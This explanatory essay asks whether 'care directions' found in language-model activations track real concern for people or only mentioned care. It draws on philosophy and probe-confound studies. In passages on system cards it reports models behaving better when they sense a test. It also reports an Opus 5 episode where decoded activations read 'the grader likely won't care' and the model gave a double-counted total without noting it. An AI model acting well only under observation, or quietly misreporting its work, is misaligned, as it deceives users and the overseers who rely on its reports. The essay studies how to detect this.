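# Do "care directions" in language models measure motivation or only talk about care?

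## What a care direction is and why anyone wants one

A care direction is a pattern in the internal activity of a language model, the type of AI system behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. Researchers compute it by running the model on a set of caring texts and a set of uncaring texts, averaging its internal numbers over each set, and subtracting one average from the other. They can then score new text by how far the model's activity lies along the direction. They can also add the direction to that activity while the model is writing to change the text it produces.

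The same method works for honesty, emotions and many other concepts. Care attracts interest because a model that treats people well in every conversation anyone has checked might do so for different reasons. The effect on people may influence its choices, or training may have fitted it to what graders reward. These are different motivations, where "motivation" means whatever systematically makes a model favour some outcomes over others, whether or not it feels anything.

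### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers and revises it layer by layer. Each layer is a block of arithmetic whose settings come from training. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model uses the newest token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

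In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) studied three small open models whose activations contain 3,072, 3,584 and 4,096 numbers. Models of this size have up to 32 layers, so a hundred-token paragraph can produce about three thousand activations, and researchers must choose which to keep. Cadile used activations from five layers and averaged them over the tokens of each text. The method in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) keeps only the position just before the model's answer.

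Researchers study a model's activations because whatever the model works out about a text before producing its next word passes through these numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about a model's computations but opaque to a human reader. A direction is one way to reduce several thousand of these numbers to a single number that a person can interpret.

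### From two sets of text to a direction

*AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on building contrasts between prompts automatically, gives the calculation in its usual form. With h for an activation, and the upright bar read as "given", the contrastive direction for care is

d = mean(h | caring texts) − mean(h | uncaring texts)

For example, suppose each activation has three numbers, and the activations average (4, 1, 2) on the caring texts and (1, 1, 6) on the uncaring texts. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 0, −4). The middle number is 0 because its average is the same in both sets. The difference has length 5, and dividing by that length, as most researchers do, gives the direction d = (0.6, 0, −0.8).

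A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off activations. With a contrastive direction, the probe is the projection of a new activation onto d:

s = h · d

To score a text, one multiplies its activation by the direction, number by number, and adds up the products. If the direction is (0.6, 0, −0.8), an activation of (2, 5, 1) scores 1.2 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.4 and an activation of (2, 5, 6) scores 1.2 + 0 − 4.8 = −3.6, so the first text lies further towards the caring side.

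AUROC, a common measure of how well a probe works, is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen caring text above a randomly chosen uncaring one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means that every caring text scores above every uncaring one.

Steering uses the same d to intervene. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces each activation at a chosen layer with

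h' = h + αd

where α sets the strength of the push. With α = 5, the activation (2, 5, 1) becomes (5, 5, −3), and its score climbs from 0.4 to 5.4. A negative α pushes towards the uncaring side. Any sufficiently hard push will change a model's output somehow, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* compares the effect of a direction with that of random directions of equal length.

Researchers ablate a direction d by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) traces this procedure to earlier work by Arditi and colleagues. If the model can no longer do something after ablation, that is evidence that d, or something entangled with it, mattered for the task.

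A high score on a care direction means that the activation resembles those the model computes on caring text. Testing whether this resemblance affects what the model does next requires changing the activation.

### The reason for looking inside

A user might ask an assistant for help with a loan application and mention that the money is for rent. One assistant warns her about the interest rate because its choice of answer depends on how she will fare. Another gives the same warning because answers with such warnings scored well in training. Their transcripts could be identical, but the assistants would behave differently in a conversation that nobody grades, or in one where the grader prefers a pleasant answer to a useful one.

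The second pattern is oversight-tracking, which is good behaviour that depends on being watched, graded or corrected. Models could plausibly learn it because developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant partly by rewarding the outputs that human or automated graders prefer. This training selects for whatever earns the reward, and both concern for users and skill at predicting the grader's preferences would earn it.

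The two are hard to separate with behavioural tests, because a model being tested is also being graded. Researchers can disguise the test, but then they need to know whether the disguise worked. The reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer offers some help, though less than it used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects monitoring through outputs and written reasoning to become less effective as models do more of their computation without putting it into words. He cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's report on the new models' capabilities and risks, describes Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling the contents of its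 own written reasoning. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Internal readings in current safety assessments

Developers already examine a model's activations before releasing it, often to look for awareness of being tested. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used two tools. One was a contrastive direction, which is the average activation on prompts that framed a situation as a test minus the average on prompts that described the same situation without that framing. The other was an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe an activation briefly in English.

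Anthropic's researchers removed audit conversations that openly mentioned evaluation, then found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's remaining turns. Most of these signs did not appear in the visible text. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. In 465 transcripts from ordinary internal coding work, the rate of evaluation awareness was roughly 0.3%. The contrastive direction was a weaker instrument than the verbalizer. Anthropic called it "somewhat noisy" and found that it correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's output.

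In one example from the same card, the model played a virtual assistant for a fictional credit union. A user asked to add a beneficiary to some accounts and then hinted at possible suicidal thoughts, and the model gently brought up crisis lines. Its written reasoning discussed a person in potential distress and never mentioned a test. The verbalizer's descriptions, however, included an assistant "being systematically evaluated against a rubric" and showing warm crisis support. The model could have recognized an evaluation and still been responding to the user's distress, just as a nurse can attend to a patient while knowing that an inspector is in the room. The descriptions don't show which of the two led the model to bring up crisis lines.

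Anthropic also ran a steering experiment on an early version of the model to learn whether such representations affect behaviour. Its researchers built three directions, representing being tested, being monitored and acting differently when observed, and pushed the activations away from each. Misaligned behaviour in the audits rose moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted help with misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Some of the model's good conduct in those tests seems to have depended on signals of being watched, but the effect was modest. Even under steering, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it.

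In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described a broader search with natural language autoencoders. This method, from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, trains a verbalizer to describe an activation in words and a second model to rebuild the activation from that description. The first recurring finding listed was that the model represented tasks as having a grader or hidden test to satisfy. In one expense-auditing task, whose prompt didn't mention grading, Opus 5 noticed that two rules would count the same receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to report both charges and note the overlap. The decoded text at those tokens included "the grader likely won't care", and the final report gave the double-counted total with no note. The researchers searched only conversations that other monitors had already flagged as concerning, and largely used an early snapshot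 of the model, so the findings can't establish how common such episodes are in the released version.

The closest thing in this work to a care direction is the "loving" direction in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then extracted a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories. The "loving" direction becomes active when a user writes that everything is terrible and Claude replies with sympathy. The researchers suggest monitoring such directions during training and deployment, where a spike in desperation, for instance, could be an early warning of misconduct.

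### What a perfect score leaves open

A direction may separate caring from uncaring text perfectly and still carry no information about what motivates the model. The first problem is how the texts were produced. Cadile generated the caring texts with a system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation, describing an assistant that "deeply values human wellbeing and emotional connection" and puts compassion first even if it does the task less well. The prompt for the uncaring texts describes a "task-focused" assistant that treats everything in the scenario as "variables to be optimized". The two prompts differ in at least the following ways.

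| Property | Caring prompt | Uncaring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 36 words | 32 words |
| Characteristic words | wellbeing, distress, empathy, compassion | objectives, effectiveness, variables, optimized |
| People | Two references to humans | None |
| Tone | Warm | Managerial |
| Sentence form | A condition ("when faced with") and a concession ("even when") | Plain statements of aims |
| Conflict | People's needs may clash with the task | No clash in view |
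| Instruction | Put human needs first | Complete the objective |
| Character on offer | A compassionate helper | An optimizer |

Subtraction cannot isolate the property a researcher has in mind from everything else that differs between two sets of prompts. *AutoLexSteer* lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common differences, and warns that the resulting direction may encode these artifacts instead of the concept. A care direction could encode, among other things, the topic of care, a warm tone, an instruction to act kindly, a character's concern for others, or a quantity that affects the model's own choices. Of these, only the quantity that affects the model's choices is a use of care rather than a mention of it.

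Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo, wrote the caring and uncaring passages in this experiment, and the models under study read them while their activations were recorded. For Phi-3, the smallest of the three models studied, the probe at the best layer reached an AUROC of 1.0 on 15 pairs not used to build the direction. The probe could reach that score if Phi-3's activations reflected only which instruction the writer of each passage had followed, rather than any motivation of its own.

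The table also has no row for oversight. Neither prompt mentions a grader or a monitor, so the contrast gives no reason to expect the direction to distinguish an assistant that helps for the user's sake from one that helps to get a good grade. The monitoring direction in the Mythos Preview experiments has the opposite gap, because its prompts differ mainly in whether anyone is reviewing the outputs. To tell the two motives apart, an experiment would have to vary both the stakes for the user and the presence of a grader, then check which of them changes what the model does.

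## What it means to use care rather than mention it

A speaker who says that Boston is a city uses the word "Boston" to talk about a place. A speaker who says that "Boston" has six letters mentions the word, because the statement is about the word itself. The example goes back to the logician W. V. Quine, and philosophers of language treat confusing use with mention as a basic error.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Quotation* (2005) describes a practical difference between using a word and mentioning it. "'Bachelor' has eight letters" is true, but it becomes false if "bachelor" is replaced with "unmarried man", which means the same thing. The sentence mentions the word, so its spelling matters and its meaning doesn't. "Jim is a bachelor" uses the word, and the same swap doesn't change whether the sentence is true. The entry also warns that philosophers disagree about how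 to define the distinction beyond such examples.

Applying the use-mention distinction to a language model extends it, since activations have no grammar or quotation marks. But we can still ask which changes to a request should affect the model's decision. Take the user who asks for help with a loan. Lowering the interest rate would make her better off, but rewriting her message in a colder style would not change her situation. If the model uses care, its decision to warn her should depend on what she stands to lose, however she words the request.

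A model mentions care, in this extended sense, when its activations represent care as something described, attributed, expressed or performed, without changing what the model chooses. It uses care when a representation of how others fare changes what it chooses, including when helping has a downside for the model, such as a lower grade or an unfinished task. Those cases matter because almost any motive can produce kindness when the model gives up nothing by helping.

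### Five things a care direction could encode

The five properties that a care direction could encode often occur together, but each can occur without most of the others.

| What the direction encodes | An example | A change that should move the score |
|---|---|---|
| The topic of care | A coroner's report on neglect in a nursing home | Make the report about road repairs |
| A warm tone | A parking fine that wishes the driver a lovely day | Word the fine coldly |
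| Care attributed to someone else | A sentence in a novel about a devoted sister | Make the sister indifferent |
| Care performed on instruction | A reply written under an order to be compassionate | Withdraw the order |
| Concern for others that changes choices | A curt warning that costs the speaker a sale | Remove the danger to the listener |

Attribution, one of the four that are mentions of care, includes care that a model attributes to itself as well as to other people. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, draws a parallel distinction for pleasant and unpleasant states. A man may conclude that he must be in a bad mood because his girlfriend tells him so, but that judgment is not the mood itself. Similarly, a model that represents the assistant as a caring character has a description of itself, which may or may not match what it does.

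### A swindler, a rescuer, a novelist and an employee

To count as using care, a representation of someone's welfare must make the agent favour outcomes in which that person does better. It isn't enough for the representation to change what the agent chooses. For example, a swindler who talks a widow out of her savings may speak warmly and pay close attention to how she is doing, because he has learned to call when she is lonely. His representation of her state changes what he chooses, but he uses it to take her money. One could test him by offering another scheme that pays him the same and costs her less, which he would switch to if her welfare counted for anything with him.

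Suppose a woman swims out to a stranger caught in a current, drags him back to the beach, tells him to stay inside the buoys next time and returns to her towel. A probe built on tender prose would give her words a low score, even though she risked drowning to save him. A detector that responds to tone would therefore classify the swindler as caring but not the rescuer.

The novelist is harder to classify. To write a kind nurse, she has to work out what a compassionate person would do when a patient refuses his pills, so a detailed representation of care shapes her choice of words. But the patient's welfare has no weight in her decisions, and she will kill him off if that makes a better book. She is still mentioning care rather than using it, even though her representation of care drives what she writes. Williams makes a similar point about an actor, who keeps track of how much pain his injured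 character is in without feeling any of it. Language models learn from enormous amounts of writing about characters, so it is a serious possibility that their representations of care work the same way.

Finally, an oversight-tracking model is like an employee who is patient with confused customers while the manager is on the shop floor and short with them when she leaves. On a watched shift he may attend closely to what each customer needs, because the manager can tell good service from bad. An experimenter who visited only then would correctly find that customers' needs change what he does on those shifts. But a motivation has to favour certain outcomes *systematically*, so the experimenter would need to see the unwatched shifts to learn that customers' needs matter to the employee only as a way of pleasing the manager.

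### Wanting to be caring and wanting someone to be well

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) distinguishes two desires that can both be described as wanting to do what is right. A person may want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Philosophers call this a desire *de dicto* (about what the words say). Or she may want her sick neighbour to reach the hospital, which happens to be the right thing to want. This is a desire *de re* (about the thing itself). Bosco (2025) explains in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?* that Smith thinks a good person responds directly to features such as kindness and fairness, and that someone moved by rightness in the abstract has made a fetish of it. Lillehammer (1997) notes in *Smith on moral fetishism* that Smith elsewhere makes essentially the same point by contrasting instrumental with non-instrumental desires. If I want my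 neighbour to recover only because that would be right, her recovery is a means to my doing right.

A language model could have the corresponding aim of doing what a caring assistant would do. Training might well produce this aim, since developers describe the assistant they want in similar terms. Unlike the employee, such a model would behave the same way with nobody watching. But its behaviour would depend on how it thinks a caring assistant acts. Suppose a user is about to put her savings into a business that will fail. If the model has learned that caring assistants are gentle and encouraging, it may encourage her. A model that wanted her to keep her savings would warn her.

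Lillehammer, one of Smith's critics, argues that wanting to do right under that description is not a fetish, and that caring directly about the particular thing is not always morally preferable. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, traces the *de dicto* view to Kant's motive of duty and finds that the *de re* view has replaced it in recent years. The case of an AI assistant gives Lillehammer's side some support. A model concerned only for its user might help her take revenge on a colleague, whereas one that aims to do what a caring assistant would do may take the colleague into account. Developers could reasonably want either motive, or both, but they would need to know which one their model had, because the two lead to different mistakes.

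Smith's contrast also suggests that a care direction could miss the motive. Wanting a woman to keep her savings requires a representation of her and of her money, but not the concept of care. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes something similar about a component of an earlier Claude model that researchers had labelled "sycophancy", the habit of flattering people. A model can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the component need not represent that concept. Likewise, subtracting activations on texts about efficiency from activations on texts about compassion may find the concept of compassion but miss the model's concern for people, if it has any.

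### The argument from choice

The argument against reading a motive off two sets of separated texts is short:

1. What makes something a motive is its role in choice.
2. When a direction separates caring from uncaring texts, this shows only that the activations carry information about the difference.
3. So separating the texts does not, by itself, identify a motive.

Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. In his second example, a model represents the complete thought that lenders often refuse a certain group of people. This could still be either a belief or a goal, which would have the same content but very different effects on what the model does.

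None of this requires a model to have a mind. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further and argues that language agents, which use a language model to decide how to act, would have desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts of desire. On one of those accounts, a desire consists entirely of dispositions to behave and think in certain ways. A reader who believes that real motives involve feeling can reserve the word "motive" for people and animals, but that still leaves open what makes a model favour one outcome over another.

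Under the functional definition, a motive need not be a single thing inside the model. Williams borrows a distinction from the philosopher Chandra Sripada between a scale of value that summarizes choices and one that generates them. An economist can predict a shopper's purchases by assigning numbers to her preferences, even though she has never calculated such numbers herself. Similarly, a model might favour its users' welfare across thousands of decisions through many separate mechanisms. It would then have the motive, but no single direction would capture it.

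Several papers support the claim that a system can contain information it does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, explains that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the same point about brains, where a signal that cannot reach other areas plays no part in producing behaviour, however easy it is to decode. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) proves this can happen by constructing a simple network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

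For example, suppose the first number in a model's activation is the amount in dollars that a user stands to lose, and the second is 1 if her message is warm and 0 if it is cold. The later layers produce a warning whenever the first number exceeds 100. A probe that reads the second number separates warm from cold messages with an AUROC of 1.0, but setting that number to zero in every conversation changes none of the warnings. The probe would have the same AUROC in a different model whose later layers produced a warning whenever the second number was 1.

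Real networks show this gap too. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues (2021) erased a property from a model's activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. As a check, they also erased the same number of random directions. They concluded that how well a probe could find a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

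To find out what a representation contributes to a model's choices, someone has to change the representation, because a reading can go along with the choices without contributing to them. In an experiment that Williams discusses, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave models a command for ending a conversation. The models tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they reported made them less happy. Ren and colleagues compare this to an animal's escape behaviour. Williams replies that the models may simply have learned which topics are inappropriate, and that this judgment could produce both the unhappy reports and the decision to leave.

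### Harding's criteria for representation

Harding (2023) turns this requirement into a procedure in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She asks when a model's activations represent a property of its input text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science.

Her Information criterion requires the activations to carry information about the property. A probe shows this if it works on texts outside its training set. Cadile's probe meets the criterion for whatever distinguishes the two sets of passages.

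Her Use criterion is that the model draws on this information to perform a task. To test it, a researcher reduces the information, leaves the activation otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the model does worse. Both halves of that instruction are difficult. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so erasing what one probe detects may leave behind what the model itself relies on. Harding therefore requires the intervention to make every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers less certain. With g for such a probe, h for the activation and a for the intervention, the condition is

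H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A probe that is 95% sure a text is caring has an entropy of about 0.29 bits. If the intervention leaves it at 50%, the entropy rises to 1 bit, the most it can be when there are two options.

The other difficulty is that one activation carries information about many properties. Harding's example is a sentence with a missing verb, "The man with the children ... at us", where the model should prefer "waves" to "wave". The model may use information about which nouns are singular and about how the sentence fits together, and trying to erase one could damage the other. Erasing a care direction could likewise damage information about tone and topic. If a model then stops helping people, the erasure may have removed information about who was in trouble, or only the ability to write a sympathetic sentence.

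The remaining criterion is misrepresentation, which means that an activation should be able to get the property wrong. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) explains the idea with a rock and a thermometer. Both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of representing it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a test for models, which is to copy the relevant information from a text that has the property into the activation for a text that lacks it, and check whether the model becomes more likely to make the corresponding mistake. For example, if a model represented kindness in this sense, the copying could make it treat a brusque stranger as kind.

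According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), mainstream theories require all three criteria, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes claims less general. For the question about care, though, the tie to a task is useful. If erasing a care direction ruined a model's portrait of a kind nurse, that would satisfy Harding's Use criterion for writing fiction, but it would not show whether the model warns a borrower when the warning will lower the model's grade.

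A direction can therefore meet all of Harding's criteria and still count as mentioning care rather than using it. Her account covers only how parts of a system represent properties of its input, and whether a passage describes a kind person is one such property. A claim about motivation would require a representation of how well someone is doing, and a task in which the model must choose whether to give something up to help that person.

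### The objection that there is only a character

Some philosophers and researchers would say that this search for a motive is misguided. A language model continues text, and the assistant is a character in that text. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, recommend describing chat systems as playing roles, so that people can talk about a system's apparent deception without crediting it with human characteristics it lacks. Shanahan adds in later work that a system may play a distribution of characters at once. On this view, a system writes "I'm worried about you" because the words fit the character it is playing.

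Human performers also have motives of their own. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) gives the example of Roberta, who plays a Ruthless Queen in a game of make-believe but herself wants to keep the game going and have a good time. The objection continues that a language model has nothing that corresponds to Roberta. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that these systems cannot plausibly have even the intentions that meaningful speech requires. If that is right, a model only performs care, and a care direction could measure nothing more than that performance.

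One can accept most of this objection but reject its conclusion, which depends on the assumption that a motive must belong to a performer behind the role. If there is no performer with separate aims, then whatever governs the character's choices governs what the system does. For example, when an assistant character can send emails, the emails it sends are real. It matters to borrowers whether a character warns them only when someone is grading it or also when no one is, even if philosophers disagree about what the warnings mean. When a role leads a model to protect people's interests in situations that no instruction covered, even when this interferes with its other aims, the model is using care for as long as the role lasts.

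*What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, by Chalmers, offers a vocabulary for this position. He treats what a user talks to as a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and ties it to a particular conversation instead of to the model as a whole. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that Chalmers introduces these terms by stipulation. Using them doesn't establish that a model really wants anything, but the functional definition of motivation doesn't imply that it does.

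The objection does limit how far any finding generalizes. If a motive belongs to a character, a prompt that brings out a different character may remove it. A result about the default assistant would therefore apply only to that assistant until experiments on other characters and speakers showed that it held more widely.

### The objection that one concept does both jobs

Another objection accepts the distinction between use and mention but denies that it matters much in practice. Networks reuse what they learn, so a model that has learned from novels and letters what distress is is unlikely to develop a second representation of distress for its own decisions. Anthropic's emotion directions offer some support for this. As Williams reports, the model reuses the same directions for the assistant, the user and characters in stories, and steering with them changes its behaviour. Use and mention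 can also coincide in ordinary language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the sentence "Quine said that quotation 'has a certain anomalous feature'", in which the quoted words report both what Quine claimed and how he put it. If care works like this, the direction that researchers find in descriptions of care also affects the model's own decisions, and finding it there is evidence that the model uses care as well as mentioning it.

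Reuse of this kind is plausible. A model with no representation of distress could not respond to anyone's distress, so finding one does rule something out. But other motives need the same representation. The swindler and the rescuer can both tell when someone is in trouble, and so can the employee who is kind only on watched shifts. To compare two explanations of a model's good behaviour, one asks how strongly each would lead us to expect the evidence:

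new odds = old odds × P(probe works | model uses care) / P(probe works | model tracks oversight)

Suppose a probe would separate caring from uncaring texts in 98% of models that use care and 97% of models that track oversight. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.01, so a successful probe would move someone who thought the two explanations equally likely from 50% to 50.3% in favour of care. The ratio will be close to 1 for any concept that both kinds of model need.

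Reuse also makes a high score harder to interpret. If a model uses the same direction to describe a tender scene, notice that a user is upset and decide whether to help her, a high score doesn't show which of these it is doing. Researchers would have to change the direction while the model is deciding and see whether that changes how it treats the people who stand to gain or lose.

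## What a contrast between prompts measures

Before researchers change a care direction to see how a model's choices respond, they need to know which differences between the prompts produced it. Cadile's caring and uncaring prompts differ in at least eight ways, and simple algebra shows how much each difference contributes to the direction.

### Why subtraction keeps every difference

Suppose a model represents several properties of a text, such as its tone and topic, and each property adds its own contribution to the activation. Real models are messier than this, but steering relies on a similar assumption when it adds a direction to whatever the model is computing. Let p be the amount of a property in a text and v the direction along which the model represents it. Then

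h = b + p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ + noise

where b is the part that all the texts have in common. Averaging over a set of texts replaces each p with its average in that set. Subtracting the uncaring average from the caring one gives

d = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ + leftover noise

where each g is a gap: the average amount of that property in the caring texts minus the average amount in the uncaring ones.

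The common part cancels, and so does any property with the same average in both sets. *AutoLexSteer* uses this to build a direction from "treasury" to "bank". In its prompts, the model has to guess each word from a list of clues. Both lists contain "money" and "finance", and they differ only in clues such as "bonds" and "teller". Any property whose average differs between the sets stays in the direction, in proportion to the difference, whether or not the researcher had it in mind.

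Collecting more texts of the same sort doesn't solve the problem. A hundred times as many would cut the leftover noise to about a tenth, giving a more precise estimate of the same mixture. The gaps would remain because they come from how someone wrote or chose the texts.

### An example with invented numbers

A hypothetical model represents four properties of a text along perpendicular axes: the motive behind it, its topic, its tone, and whether it follows an instruction to be kind. In this example, the caring and uncaring sets differ a lot in tone and instruction, less in topic, and hardly at all in motive. The table gives made-up numbers for these differences and for two characters from the previous section, the warm swindler and the terse rescuer.

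| Property | Gap between the sets | Share of the direction's squared length | Swindler | Rescuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | 0.1 | 0.1% | −1 | 1 |
| Topic | 1 | 11% | 1 | 0 |
| Tone | 2 | 44% | 2 | 0 |
| Instruction | 2 | 44% | 0 | 0 |

The direction has length √(0.1² + 1² + 2² + 2²) = √9.01, or about 3.0. Its cosine with the motive axis is 0.1 / 3.0, or about 0.03. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular, so this care direction is almost unrelated to motive.

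The direction still separates the two sets almost perfectly. Suppose each property varies randomly from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.5. The averages of the two sets are 3.0 apart along the direction, or six standard deviations. If the variation follows a bell curve, the AUROC is about 0.99999. Removing motive from the direction would leave that figure unchanged to five decimal places. A probe that used only motive would have an AUROC of just 0.56.

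The swindler scores (−0.1 + 1 + 4 + 0) / 3.0, or about 1.63. The rescuer scores 0.1 / 3.0, or about 0.03. To match his score through motive alone, she would need a motive value of 49 instead of 1.

Matching the two sets perfectly on topic, tone and instruction would give a direction that points straight along the motive axis. But the AUROC would fall from nearly 1.0 to 0.56, so anyone who judged directions by how well they separate the texts would reject it.

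The example is also simpler than a real model because its axes are perpendicular. If the tone axis had a cosine of 0.2 with the motive axis, the tone gap of 2 would add 0.4 to the direction's component along motive, four times as much as the motive gap adds. So even if a researcher knew the motive axis and found that the care direction lay partly along it, that overlap could still come from tone.

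### Confounds planted on purpose

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) created a confound to test, on real activations, whether a direction absorbs it. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and grouped its instructions into five topics. They built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. To get a direction for each concept, they subtracted the average activation over all the concepts from the average for that concept.

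With the skewed data, the direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic, so about 72% of its squared length lay along the topic, which had nothing to do with the concept. Steering also worked less well. The benchmark score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the researchers removed the topic from the direction, the score rose to 0.583.

Deleting a confound this way requires knowing what it is, but Xenos and colleagues also propose a method that needs no topic labels. It keeps the directions along which the target concept's texts vary and discards those along which the other concepts' texts vary too. The cosine with the topic fell to 0.071, and the steering score was 0.543. This works when the unwanted property also appears in the texts for other concepts. If the caring texts were the only warm ones in a collection, the method would not discard warmth. Adding warm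 letters from swindlers might correct this.

Directions in image generators also inherit confounds from the prompts used to build them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction built from prompts about old men and young women. Moving along it changes a person's gender as well as their age.

Two directions can also resemble each other because their contrasts share an incidental difference. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.53 between the "empathetic" and "formal" directions in a small Llama model, both computed as differences of means. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to zero. Empathy and formality have little obvious in common,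 so the similarity may arise because, for example, both sets of examples were more heavily styled than the texts they were compared with. Two other ways of computing the directions lowered the cosine only to 0.49 and 0.41.

The usual defence is to write the texts in matched pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses 16 pairs of prompts to build a probe for whether a model recognizes a test. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one presents it as a user's request and the other as a test. According to the paper, the prompts in each pair match in style, length and topic, so the probe is unlikely to capture unrelated features. Matching reduces those differences, but someone still has to choose the wording for "this is a test" and "this is a real user".

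### How much the wording of a framing matters

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how that choice affects directions for evaluation awareness. The study paired each of six framings that announce an evaluation with each of six that describe ordinary use, which gave 36 directions per model. The task text inside the framings was identical, byte for byte. The study covered ten open models from four families, with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

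Two directions built from the same pair of framings, but from separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions built from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of only 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees. A single task was enough to recover the direction for a given pair of framings at a cosine of 0.99. This is because the task text was the same on both sides of each contrast, so it contributed nothing to the difference between them. Almost all that remained was the difference in framing, which barely changes from one task to the next.

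All the framings shared 27.3% of the variance in these directions, while 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the ordinary-use framing. The shared part gives some support to the view that such directions capture a real concept. But most of the variance came from the particular words that announced the test or the ordinary use.

Researchers have used these directions to ask whether larger models are better at recognizing tests. They score each model by how well its direction separates test prompts from ordinary ones, then compare the scores with model size. Noël repeated this on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the results when Noël changed only the ordinary-use framing and kept the same evaluation framing, which described a trial under human supervision.

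| Ordinary-use framing | Correlation between score and model size |
|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's task | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to write the agent framing would conclude that larger models are better at recognizing tests, while one who wrote the private chat would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 combinations, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

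Two earlier groups, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) and Manek (2026), published correlations of opposite sign, each from a single framing pair. Both values fall inside the range that Noël found, which suggests that the range is not just a result of Noël choosing strange framings. Because a correlation based on four models may be unreliable, Noël also split the test prompts into halves and estimated the trend for each framing pair on each half. After a standard correction for the smaller samples, the two sets of trends correlated at 0.87, so the trends depend on the framing and are not just noise from the choice of test prompts.

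If the score measured a property of the model, most of its variance should come from differences between models. In the main experiment, those differences accounted for 0.8% of the variance. Much of the rest arose because framings affected models differently, so the ranking of the models changed with the framing. Noël then ran the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. Differences between models accounted for 3.2% of the variance in the Qwen3 family and 13.1% in the OLMo-2 family, and the correlations with model size were again positive in some cases and negative in others.

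This pattern determines what would improve the measurement. The reliability of a comparison between models is

V_model / (V_model + V_framing/k + V_prompts/n + V_rest/kn)

where k is the number of framing pairs and n is the number of blocks of test prompts. V_model is the variance due to the models themselves, while V_framing and V_prompts measure how far the differences between models change with the framing and with the prompts. With one framing and one block, reliability was 0.018, against a conventional standard of 0.80. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, whereas unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. If models really differ as much as earlier publications suggest, about nine framings would reach the standard.

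Noël also varied details that published descriptions leave out, such as which layers to include and how the prompt file marks the end of a line. Across 12 implementations of the same published method, these choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other factor.

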